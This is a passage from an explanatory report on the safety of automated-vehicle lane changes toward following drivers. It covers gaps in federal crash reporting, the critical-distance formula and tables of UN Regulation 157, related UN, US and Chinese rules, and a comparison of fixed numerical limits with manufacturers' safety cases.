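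- both vehicles' speeds, and any braking after the lane change;
- the point of contact, since damage to a rear corner suggests that the car was still crossing;
- how long the automated vehicle had been stationary, if it had stopped.

A car hit squarely in the rear bumper may have finished a lane change two seconds earlier. In the motorway scene, the new follower would reach the automated car 3.5 seconds after that car crossed the lane marking, when it could already be travelling straight. The timing and the follower's original lane are therefore better evidence than the damage for judging whether a lane change contributed to the crash.

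Wiacek sorts rear-end crashes by whether the vehicle in front was stopped, moving at a lower constant speed or decelerating. A crash like the one on the Bay Bridge would fit under "decelerating" or "stopped", and the statistics would not show the lane change before it. Analysts looking for such cases could start with the roughly 100 crashes in which an automated vehicle was hit from behind while still moving, though they would miss any car that changed lanes and then stopped before being hit.

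The narratives have their own bias because the operators write them. Jang used a language model to extract the crash details and checked the results against the coded fields in the same reports. In 26 crashes, the coded contact areas showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other vehicle. The model's output matched in only seven of these, although it was instructed to use the contact areas described in the text. A human reader could be misled in the same way by a sentence such as "the other vehicle made contact with the rear of our vehicle", which leaves out which vehicle had just moved.

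Narratives also omit other facts. Among crashes in which the coded data named a police agency, 46 per cent had narratives in which Jang's model detected no indication that the police would learn of the crash. Teoh and colleagues found that operators had redacted some information in nearly every narrative and the entire text in a few. A lane change may therefore have occurred even if the narrative does not mention one.

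### Crashes without contact

A Tesla started the eight-vehicle crash on the Bay Bridge, and most of the vehicles did not have to touch it to be involved. Crash records may omit a vehicle that changes lanes if no other vehicle hits it.

NHTSA's Standing General Order also covers crashes in which an automated vehicle may have contributed without being touched. According to Teoh and colleagues, its first two versions required operators to report any incident to which an automated vehicle contributed or allegedly contributed, as well as any physical impact with the vehicle. An amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025 raised the damage thresholds. Waymo's current explanation of its data still refers to federal reports of crashes in which nothing touched its vehicle but someone alleged that it had contributed.

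Waymo leaves crashes in which its vehicle was not touched out of its comparison with human drivers. This is fair because police databases do not list an untouched vehicle as part of a crash, so the human benchmark omits these crashes too, and including them only for Waymo would exaggerate its crash rate. But the comparison therefore cannot show whether automated cars cause more or less of this kind of harm than human drivers do.

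Wiacek's figures from the federal database list 12 of 1,437 crashes involving light vehicles as "no impact". That is less than 1 per cent, but it is about as many as the sideswipes in which an automated vehicle was changing lanes, so leaving these crashes out could matter when studying sudden lane changes. The figures do not show what the 12 vehicles were doing.

The true number could be higher, because operators can report only the collisions they know about. A collision two vehicles back may happen several seconds after the lane change and out of the sensors' view, so the operator may not learn of it unless someone involved makes an allegation.

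Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews 78 driverless crashes that involved an injury or an airbag deployment between August 2025 and March 2026. In one, an SUV driver entering a freeway tried to go round a Waymo and hit a pickup in the next lane. The pickup broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet (4.6 metres) onto the road below, and two of its passengers reported back pain. The SUV driver changed lanes, not the Waymo, but the Waymo's position gave the driver a reason to. If the SUV never touched the Waymo, a comparison that counts only crashes involving contact with the automated vehicle would leave this one out.

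Operators could study this with recordings they already have, by checking the view behind each vehicle for about 20 seconds after every lane change and counting hard braking as well as collisions. That window is close to the average duration of the disturbances that Hou and colleagues measured. Comparing the counts with those from similar moments when the car stayed in its lane would help separate the effect of the lane change from that of ordinary traffic.

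### What driver-assistance reports leave out

No comparison like Waymo's exists for driver-assistance systems. These systems switch on and off during a trip, so a useful crash rate would have to be based on the miles driven with the system active, on the same kinds of road as the human benchmark.

The order also requires reports of Level 2 crashes only when they are more serious, such as when someone dies or goes to hospital or an airbag opens. If a driver brakes hard behind a lane-changing Level 2 car and ends up with only a dented bumper, the crash would not normally appear in the database. For Level 4 cars, the database includes many trivial contacts. In 41 per cent of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, the impact changed every vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Comparing the two sets of reports would therefore make Level 2 crashes look more severe even if the underlying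 crashes were identical.

Crashes that a car causes without touching another vehicle are probably the hardest for a manufacturer to find, because even the car's driver may not know that anyone crashed. The Bay Bridge case became known because the Tesla was hit, its driver blamed the software, and a camera in the tunnel recorded the lane change.

Teoh and colleagues recommend that NHTSA require standard mileage reports for Level 4 vehicles and record who or what was driving immediately before impact, instead of at any time in the previous 30 seconds. The second change would be just as useful for driver-assistance crashes. Adding a field for the time since the vehicle last changed lanes would let analysts find cut-ins without relying on the narrative. In its 2026 notice *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*, NHTSA asked for three more years of crash reporting, with modifications,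 for both automated driving and Level 2 systems.

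## Safety rules for automated lane changes

Automated vehicles must meet approval rules before a manufacturer can sell them. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane-keeping, is the most exact of these rules for the driver behind, because it sets a minimum gap that an engineer can calculate in metres.

### The critical distance in Regulation 157

The regulation has been in force since January 2021, and the United Nations lists 57 parties to it. It originally capped automated lane-keeping at 60 km/h. Under the version that took effect in January 2023, a system may drive at up to 130 km/h, but above 60 km/h it must be able to make a minimum-risk lane change. Planned lane changes are optional, and only cars and light vans may start one.

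For a planned lane change, UNECE begins with an aim. The automated car should try not to make an approaching vehicle slow down at all, particularly if the lane change is not urgent. Traffic sometimes makes braking necessary, and then a limit applies to how hard the new follower has to brake, unless national traffic rules are more specific. UNECE states the limit in words. As a formula, it gives the critical distance:

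$$S=\Delta v\,B+\frac{\Delta v^2}{2A}+v\,C$$

Here $v$ is the automated car's speed and $\Delta v$ is the closing speed. The first term is the distance the follower gains before it starts braking, $B$ seconds after the automated car's tyre starts to cross the marking. The second is the distance it gains while braking at a rate $A$. The third is the gap that must remain after braking, which is the distance the automated car travels in $C$ seconds.

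| | Planned lane change | Minimum-risk lane change |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 m/s² | 3.7 m/s² |
| B | 0.4 s if the car detected the follower's full width for at least one second while drifting towards the marking; otherwise 1.4 s | 0 s if the car also drifted for at least one second and signalled for at least three seconds before crossing; otherwise 0.4 or 1.4 s, as for a planned change |
| C | 1.0 s | 0.5 s towards a lane for slower traffic or the hard shoulder; otherwise 1.0 s |

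The next table applies these values to an automated car at 100 km/h with a follower at 130 km/h, and to the motorway scene, where the speeds are 90 and 126 km/h.

| | 100 and 130 km/h | 90 and 126 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Planned, B = 0.4 s | 43 m | 46 m |
| Planned, B = 1.4 s | 51 m | 56 m |
| Minimum-risk into a faster lane, B = 0 | 37 m | 39 m |
| Minimum-risk into a slower lane or the hard shoulder, B = 0 | 23 m | 26 m |

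In the motorway scene, the automated car is moving into the faster lane and the new follower is 35 metres back, so the automated car would have to wait whichever value applies.

The two main values of $B$ differ by exactly one second, the time the rule requires the car to drift for the lower value to apply. In effect, the follower's reaction time starts when the car begins to drift, provided the car's sensors have the follower's full width in view. In that case, the follower's driver can probably see the car too. At a sideways acceleration of 1 m/s², a car 0.85 metres from the lane marking takes 1.3 seconds to reach it, so it would normally qualify for the lower value. A lorry 2.5 metres wide in the centre of a 3.5-metre lane is only half a metre from the marking and takes exactly one second, so it only just qualifies.

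The value of 0.4 seconds is reasonable for an attentive driver. In the equation that Purushothaman and Manjunath fitted to lorry cut-ins, braking starts 0.21 seconds after a signalled lane-changer reaches the marking and 0.59 seconds after an unsignalled one does. Many drivers will be slower, and the last term of the formula provides most of their protection. At 43 metres, a driver whose vehicle can brake at 7 m/s² can start braking up to about 4.5 seconds after the crossing begins and still avoid contact, as long as the automated car keeps its speed.

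That last condition makes the UN distance much shorter than the one in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS would require 168 metres in the motorway scene because it accounts for hard braking by the car in front.

### Followers that are slower, or that the car has not detected

If the new follower is travelling at the same speed or more slowly, the formula is unnecessary. The gap when the crossing begins must be at least the distance the follower covers in one second, or in 0.7 seconds for a minimum-risk lane change. At 100 km/h, these distances are 28 and 19 metres.

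The minimum-risk figures are inconsistent, because they can require a shorter gap when the follower is faster. When both vehicles are travelling at 100 km/h, the follower must be at least 19 metres back. If the follower is slightly faster, and the car ahead is heading for the hard shoulder with $B$ at zero, the formula requires only 14 metres. The required gap returns to 19 metres only when the follower is about 23 km/h faster. A careful manufacturer would use whichever distance is longer.

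The car must also allow for vehicles beyond the range of its sensors. If it detects no vehicle in the target lane, it must assume that one is at the limit of its rearward range, travelling 30 km/h over the speed limit, up to a maximum of 160 km/h. It then applies the formula with $B$ at 0.4 seconds. On a road with a limit of 130 km/h, a car travelling at 100 km/h needs a rearward range of 81 metres. At 60 km/h it needs 156 metres, because the assumed vehicle is approaching it much faster. A car with a short rearward range may have to speed up before it can leave a slow lane.

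The cap of 160 km/h is too low for the fastest roads. On a stretch of German autobahn without a speed limit, a driver doing 200 km/h could be just out of range, 81 metres back, when a car at 100 km/h starts to cross into their lane. If that driver takes one second to react, they need to brake at 7.3 m/s² just to avoid contact. The later supplement listed by GlobalAutoRegs seems to be aimed at this case, since it confines planned lane changes to roads where the system can handle the speed of approaching vehicles.

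### Signalling, steering and braking

Regulation 157 requires the indicator to stay on for the whole procedure, but for a planned lane change it leaves the time between the first flash and the crossing to national traffic rules. Early signalling reduces the critical distance only for a minimum-risk lane change, where three seconds of signalling shortens it by the distance the gap closes in 0.4 seconds. This caution about relying on the indicator seems right, given how little effect the indicator had in the recordings of human drivers. During a minimum-risk manoeuvre, the car must also turn off its hazard lights while it changes lanes, because they would make the indicator impossible to make out.

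The sideways movement should be one continuous motion with a sideways acceleration of no more than about 1 m/s², not counting acceleration from the curve of the road. In a minimum-risk manoeuvre, the car normally has to wait three seconds before starting to change lanes. It can start sooner if the hard shoulder is about to end, for example, or if the lane change would be no more critical than a planned one.

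The rules on braking matter more to the follower. If the automated car slows down during the lane change, its system must account for this when assessing the gap. For example, a follower braking at 3 m/s² behind a car braking at 2 m/s² loses its extra speed at only 1 m/s², a third of the rate in the basic formula.

If the follower's time gap is too short when the lane change ends, the automated car must not brake any harder for at least two seconds. UNECE allows exceptions for an imminent collision, a new speed limit and keeping a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. Keeping a safe distance is probably the most common reason to brake after entering a lane, so the rule does little for a follower when the car has moved into a slowing queue. Checking the traffic ahead in the target lane before moving would help more.

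### Driving partly into the next lane

If a broken-down van is partly on the hard shoulder, with only its right-hand side sticking out into the lane, an automated car does not need the whole of the next lane to pass it. Regulation 157 lets the car put its wheels over the lane marking to get round an obstacle if a normal lane change is impossible and the manoeuvre adds no risk.

An automated vehicle that crosses a lane marking must keep enough room around other vehicles and return fully to its lane afterwards. The critical distance applies only if the vehicle crosses the marking by more than one metre.

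That threshold is lenient. A car in the middle of the next lane may be only 0.85 metres from the marking, so an automated car that intruded by 0.9 metres would touch that car without triggering the numerical check. The rules rely on the general duty to leave enough sideways room to prevent this, and that duty doesn't specify a distance.

### When the automated car is the follower

Regulation 157 also covers the opposite case, in which someone cuts in on the automated car. The car must avoid a collision if the other vehicle holds its speed, its sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds, and the time to collision is longer than:

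$$\frac{\Delta v}{2\times 6}+0.35$$

The result is in seconds, with $\Delta v$ in metres per second, measured from when the other vehicle's tyre is 0.3 metres past the marking. The formula allows the car 0.35 seconds to respond before braking at 6 m/s². At a closing speed of 30 km/h, the automated car has to cope with a vehicle that moves in about 9 metres ahead, but when it makes a planned lane change itself at that closing speed, it has to leave a human driver behind it at least 43 metres.

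After another vehicle cuts in, the automated car has to restore its following distance without harsh braking and have a strategy against string instability, in which a slowdown grows as it passes back through traffic. UNECE sets no numerical limit on how much the car may amplify a slowdown.

### The test for an evasive lane crossing

None of the critical distances apply to a swerve. Paragraph 5.3.5 of the regulation has separate conditions for crossing a marking to avoid an imminent collision:

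- the system has enough information about the traffic in front, beside and behind to judge the risk;
- the swerve is at least as safe as braking, for the occupants and for other road users;
- it does not cause a collision with anyone in the car's predicted path;
- it does not force another vehicle in the next lane to "unmanageably decelerate".

The system should also avoid the need to swerve, where possible, if the hazard was within its detection range before the collision became imminent. If a planned swerve would cross the lane marking by more than 30 centimetres, the system must switch on the indicator, unless national rules differ.

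The paragraph gives no figure for "unmanageably". For planned lane changes, UNECE forbids making a follower "unreasonably decelerate" and defines this with a 3 m/s² limit. For a swerve, the manufacturer and the approval authority have to agree on what "unmanageably" means. The table shows how the required gap depends on that meaning at the motorway scene's closing speed of 10 m/s. Each distance is the smallest gap at the marking that lets the follower avoid contact.

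| Hardest braking counted as manageable | Follower brakes 0.77 s after the crossing begins | Follower brakes after 1.4 s |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7 m/s², the minimum-risk limit | 21 m | 28 m |
| 5 m/s², where UNECE's emergency braking begins | 18 m | 24 m |
| 7 m/s², hard braking on a dry road | 15 m | 21 m |

The 0.77 seconds comes from the lorry equation for an unsignalled swerve. The assumed reaction time matters about as much as the braking limit, so specifying the deceleration alone would not settle the question. But on any of these readings, the car in the motorway scene could swerve in front of a follower 35 metres back, even though it could not make a planned lane change there.

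The comparison with braking is harder to interpret because its wording allows two readings. Suppose a car at 108 km/h first detects the van 52 metres ahead, where braking would only soften the crash and a swerve would just avoid it. The swerve is better for the car's occupants and anyone in the van, but worse for the driver in the next lane. The extra risk to that driver rules out the swerve if it has to be as safe as braking for each person, but it probably passes if it only has to be as safe for all of them together. The second reading seems more sensible, since almost every swerve into an occupied lane would fail the first.

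### Driver-assistance systems

Two other UN regulations cover lane changes supervised by a driver. Regulation 79, on steering equipment, covers lane changes the driver commands, usually with the indicator. It uses the same formula for the critical distance, with values of 3 m/s², 0.4 seconds and one second, which give the 43 metres in the first example.

Regulation 171, in force since 22 September 2024 according to UNECE, also covers systems that start a lane change themselves. Mattas and colleagues applied it on Interstate 24, calculating the critical distance by allowing the following vehicle 1.4 seconds before it brakes at 3 m/s². With a final gap of one second, the critical distance is 51 metres, the same as in the stricter case under Regulation 157.

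So a supervised car must leave the same gap as an unsupervised one, or nearly the same. This makes sense for the driver behind it in the new lane, who needs the same room whether the human or the system was supposed to check the mirror. Supervision does change who is responsible for a bad lane change.

The Council of the EU listed all three regulations for possible amendment at the June 2026 session of the UN vehicle forum. UN News reports that the forum amended about 90 regulations at that session to clarify how they apply to self-driving vehicles.

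### Regulation 185 and the global technical regulation

At the same session, on 24 June 2026, the forum adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rules are in two texts because they fall under two treaties. UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement, in which authorities approve vehicles before sale. Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes countries without such approvals, such as the United States. Regulation 185 covers cars, buses, vans, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles.

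Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026) is dated 30 July and gives countries six months to respond. Unless more than a fifth of the parties object, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force when that period ends, probably at the end of January 2027. UN News had reported in June that the rules would take effect in about a month. The regulation will not bind a country that objects or gives notice that it does not intend to apply it yet.

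The global regulation, by contrast, is established by a vote of the forum, after which each country starts its own process for adopting all or part of it (NHTSA, *Notice and Request for Comment*, 2026). A country that decides it cannot do so must tell the forum why.

Neither text appears to contain a limit like the 3 m/s² one. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft global regulation, found general duties but no quantitative performance requirements. Under these duties, the system must drive without causing a collision, detect and respond to relevant objects and events, and try to reduce the severity of any crash it cannot avoid. In session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced*, the drafting group's Japanese co-chair similarly said that both texts rely less on strict pass/fail criteria than on the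 manufacturer's safety management, its safety case, and monitoring of the vehicles in use.

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is free of unreasonable risk. For a lane change, a manufacturer might claim that its cars never force the vehicle behind to brake dangerously, and support this with simulations, track tests and road recordings. The authority can audit the evidence or ask for more tests.

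The rule most relevant to sudden lane changes is paragraph 6.1.2.3 of the draft Regulation 185, on unreasonable disruption of traffic. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises a British proposal from April 2026 on how to interpret it. Under the proposal, joining from a slip road, slowing for traffic lights and waiting to turn would not break the rule, even though each can make other people adjust their speed. Nobody could merge into busy traffic otherwise. The proposal does not define how much braking by the new follower is too much.

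Systems must also be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers would have to explain how they apply this standard but could choose among methods, and no method would be presumed better. The choice could matter a good deal for cut-ins, because the two UN models of a careful driver start braking at quite different times.

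The guidance is unfinished. GlobalAutoRegs lists a plan to adopt it in March 2027, after Regulation 185 should already be in force. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes an earlier draft as explanatory, with no new obligations, so manufacturers would not strictly have to follow a braking limit even if a later version suggested one.

### The United States

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards. According to a March 2026 analysis by Sidley, no federal regulation specifically covers automated driving, so no federal rule sets the gap an automated car must leave when it changes lanes. The crash-reporting order applies only after a crash.

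The global regulation does not change this by itself. NHTSA asked for comments on the draft in January 2026, including on conflicts with existing American standards. One fairly basic conflict is that federal law requires safety standards to be specific and objective, and a safety case is neither in the legal sense. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its own rules. If NHTSA wrote a binding standard for lane changes, it would probably have to resemble Regulation 157, which has a numerical requirement and a test, more than Regulation 185.

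According to GlobalAutoRegs, the agency opened a year-long consultation on new voluntary guidance on 31 July 2026. The guidance may include chapters on safety cases, driving competence and obeying the traffic laws of different states. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in Congress in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's powers over automated vehicles and replace the current mix of state rules with a federal framework.

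State traffic law fills some of the gap. For example, California's Vehicle Code lets a driver move left or right only when they can do so with "reasonable safety", and requires a signal if another vehicle may be affected, but it doesn't set a minimum distance from other vehicles. A police officer or court decides afterward whether the lane change was reasonable, usually because there was a crash or a near miss.

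Since July 2026, a 2024 California law, Assembly Bill 1777, has allowed police to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when a car with no driver to ticket appears to break a traffic law. These notices give the state a record of bad lane changes that did not end in a crash, but only those an officer noticed.

### China

China published a binding national standard, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026 for cars, buses and goods vehicles with Level 3 or Level 4 systems, according to GlobalAutoRegs. It applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028.

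If the person in the driver's seat of a Level 3 vehicle fails to take over, the system must be able to change lanes as part of its minimum-risk manoeuvre. Regulation 157 has a comparable requirement above 60 km/h. These requirements presumably exist because a car stopped in a live lane is a serious hazard. But changing lanes to reach the hard shoulder shifts the risk to road users behind the vehicle in the lanes it crosses, so the benefit of the requirement depends on how well the system checks those lanes.

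According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), China's representative told the UN working group in January 2026 that China's national rules build on the draft global regulation and add more detailed provisions. A country can thus accept the safety-case approach and still add its own requirements.

### Fixed limits or safety cases

The strongest argument for a fixed limit is that people other than the manufacturer can check whether a vehicle obeys it. Mattas and colleagues needed only satellite positioning and a second car to find out whether systems on Interstate 24 kept to the UN distance, and did not need to know how the software worked. This advantage grows as manufacturers move to end-to-end systems, in which one AI model does everything from perception to steering. Japan warned the UN drafting group in October 2026 that such systems make it hard to see how a decision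 came about or to trace the cause of an accident. The gap that such a system leaves can still be measured without that information.

A fixed limit also applies equally to all manufacturers. Under IEEE 2846, by contrast, developers must consider a specified set of assumptions but choose the values themselves.

Yet a limit is only as reliable as the measurements that go into it. If the automated car in the motorway scene measures the follower's speed as 108 km/h instead of 126, it calculates a critical distance of 31 metres instead of 46. It then pulls out 35 metres ahead of the follower, which appears to satisfy the rule, but the follower would have to brake at 8.3 m/s² to keep the one-second gap that the rule is meant to guarantee. The formula cannot detect such errors, so a safety case should include evidence of how often the sensors make them.

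The formula also leaves out the road surface. It uses a braking rate of 3 m/s² even when snow limits the follower to 1.5 m/s², which would double the braking term in the motorway scene from 17 to 33 metres. It also ignores the driver behind the follower, who may be too close to stop. Because a simulation or a track test can only sample a few situations, a manufacturer could design a system that passes the tests and performs worse elsewhere. A good safety case would have to address all of these problems.

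That depends on the manufacturer that writes the document and the authority that reads it. The European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, raised a similar worry about draft rules for automated vehicles. It welcomed a requirement that the vehicles anticipate what other road users will do, but objected that the rules included no explicit assessment of this. Regulation 185 may have the same weakness. According to a British paper of September 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs also summarises, some of the regulation's requirements have no specific provision for assessing them.

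Monitoring cars in use is meant to catch problems that the approval process misses. Crashes are too rare to reveal these problems quickly, and manufacturers may never learn of crashes that happen behind a lane-changing car. Hard braking is easier to count. If a fleet made 30,000 lane changes and none forced the car behind in the new lane to brake at more than 3 m/s², a regulator could be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate of such braking was below one in 10,000 lane changes. A large fleet could make 30,000 lane changes within days.

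The European Commission has tested some measures of this kind on the American SHRP2 recordings, which included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead ranked a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen piece of normal driving 88.3% of the time, and time to collision did so 83.2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. These results are useful, but crashes are so rare in ordinary traffic that even the better measure would raise many false alarms. For lane changes, the monitoring would also have to include the distance between the automated car and the vehicle behind it.

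Some rules already combine the two approaches. Regulation 157 combines its critical distance with a general duty to avoid unreasonable risk, and the European Union's approval rules for fully automated vehicles require documentary evidence of safety as well as performance requirements and tests. It is probably sensible to set a fixed limit on the braking that a planned lane change may impose on the new follower, since that driver has no say in the manoeuvre and no way to read a safety case, and to leave sensor errors, bad weather and swerves to the manufacturer's evidence. Regulation 185 does not prevent a manufacturer from using the older critical distance as part of its safety case, and an authority could reasonably ask a manufacturer that left it out to explain why.

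A limit on the follower's braking could still be added to the UN rules. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, calls the new rules the beginning of an evolving framework. The UN group responsible for the second phase is due to first meet in The Hague on 7 December 2026 and to deliver its proposals by January 2029. Its topics include early-warning measures of safety, and its terms of reference call for rules that are performance-based and technology-neutral. A limit on the follower's braking would meet both conditions.
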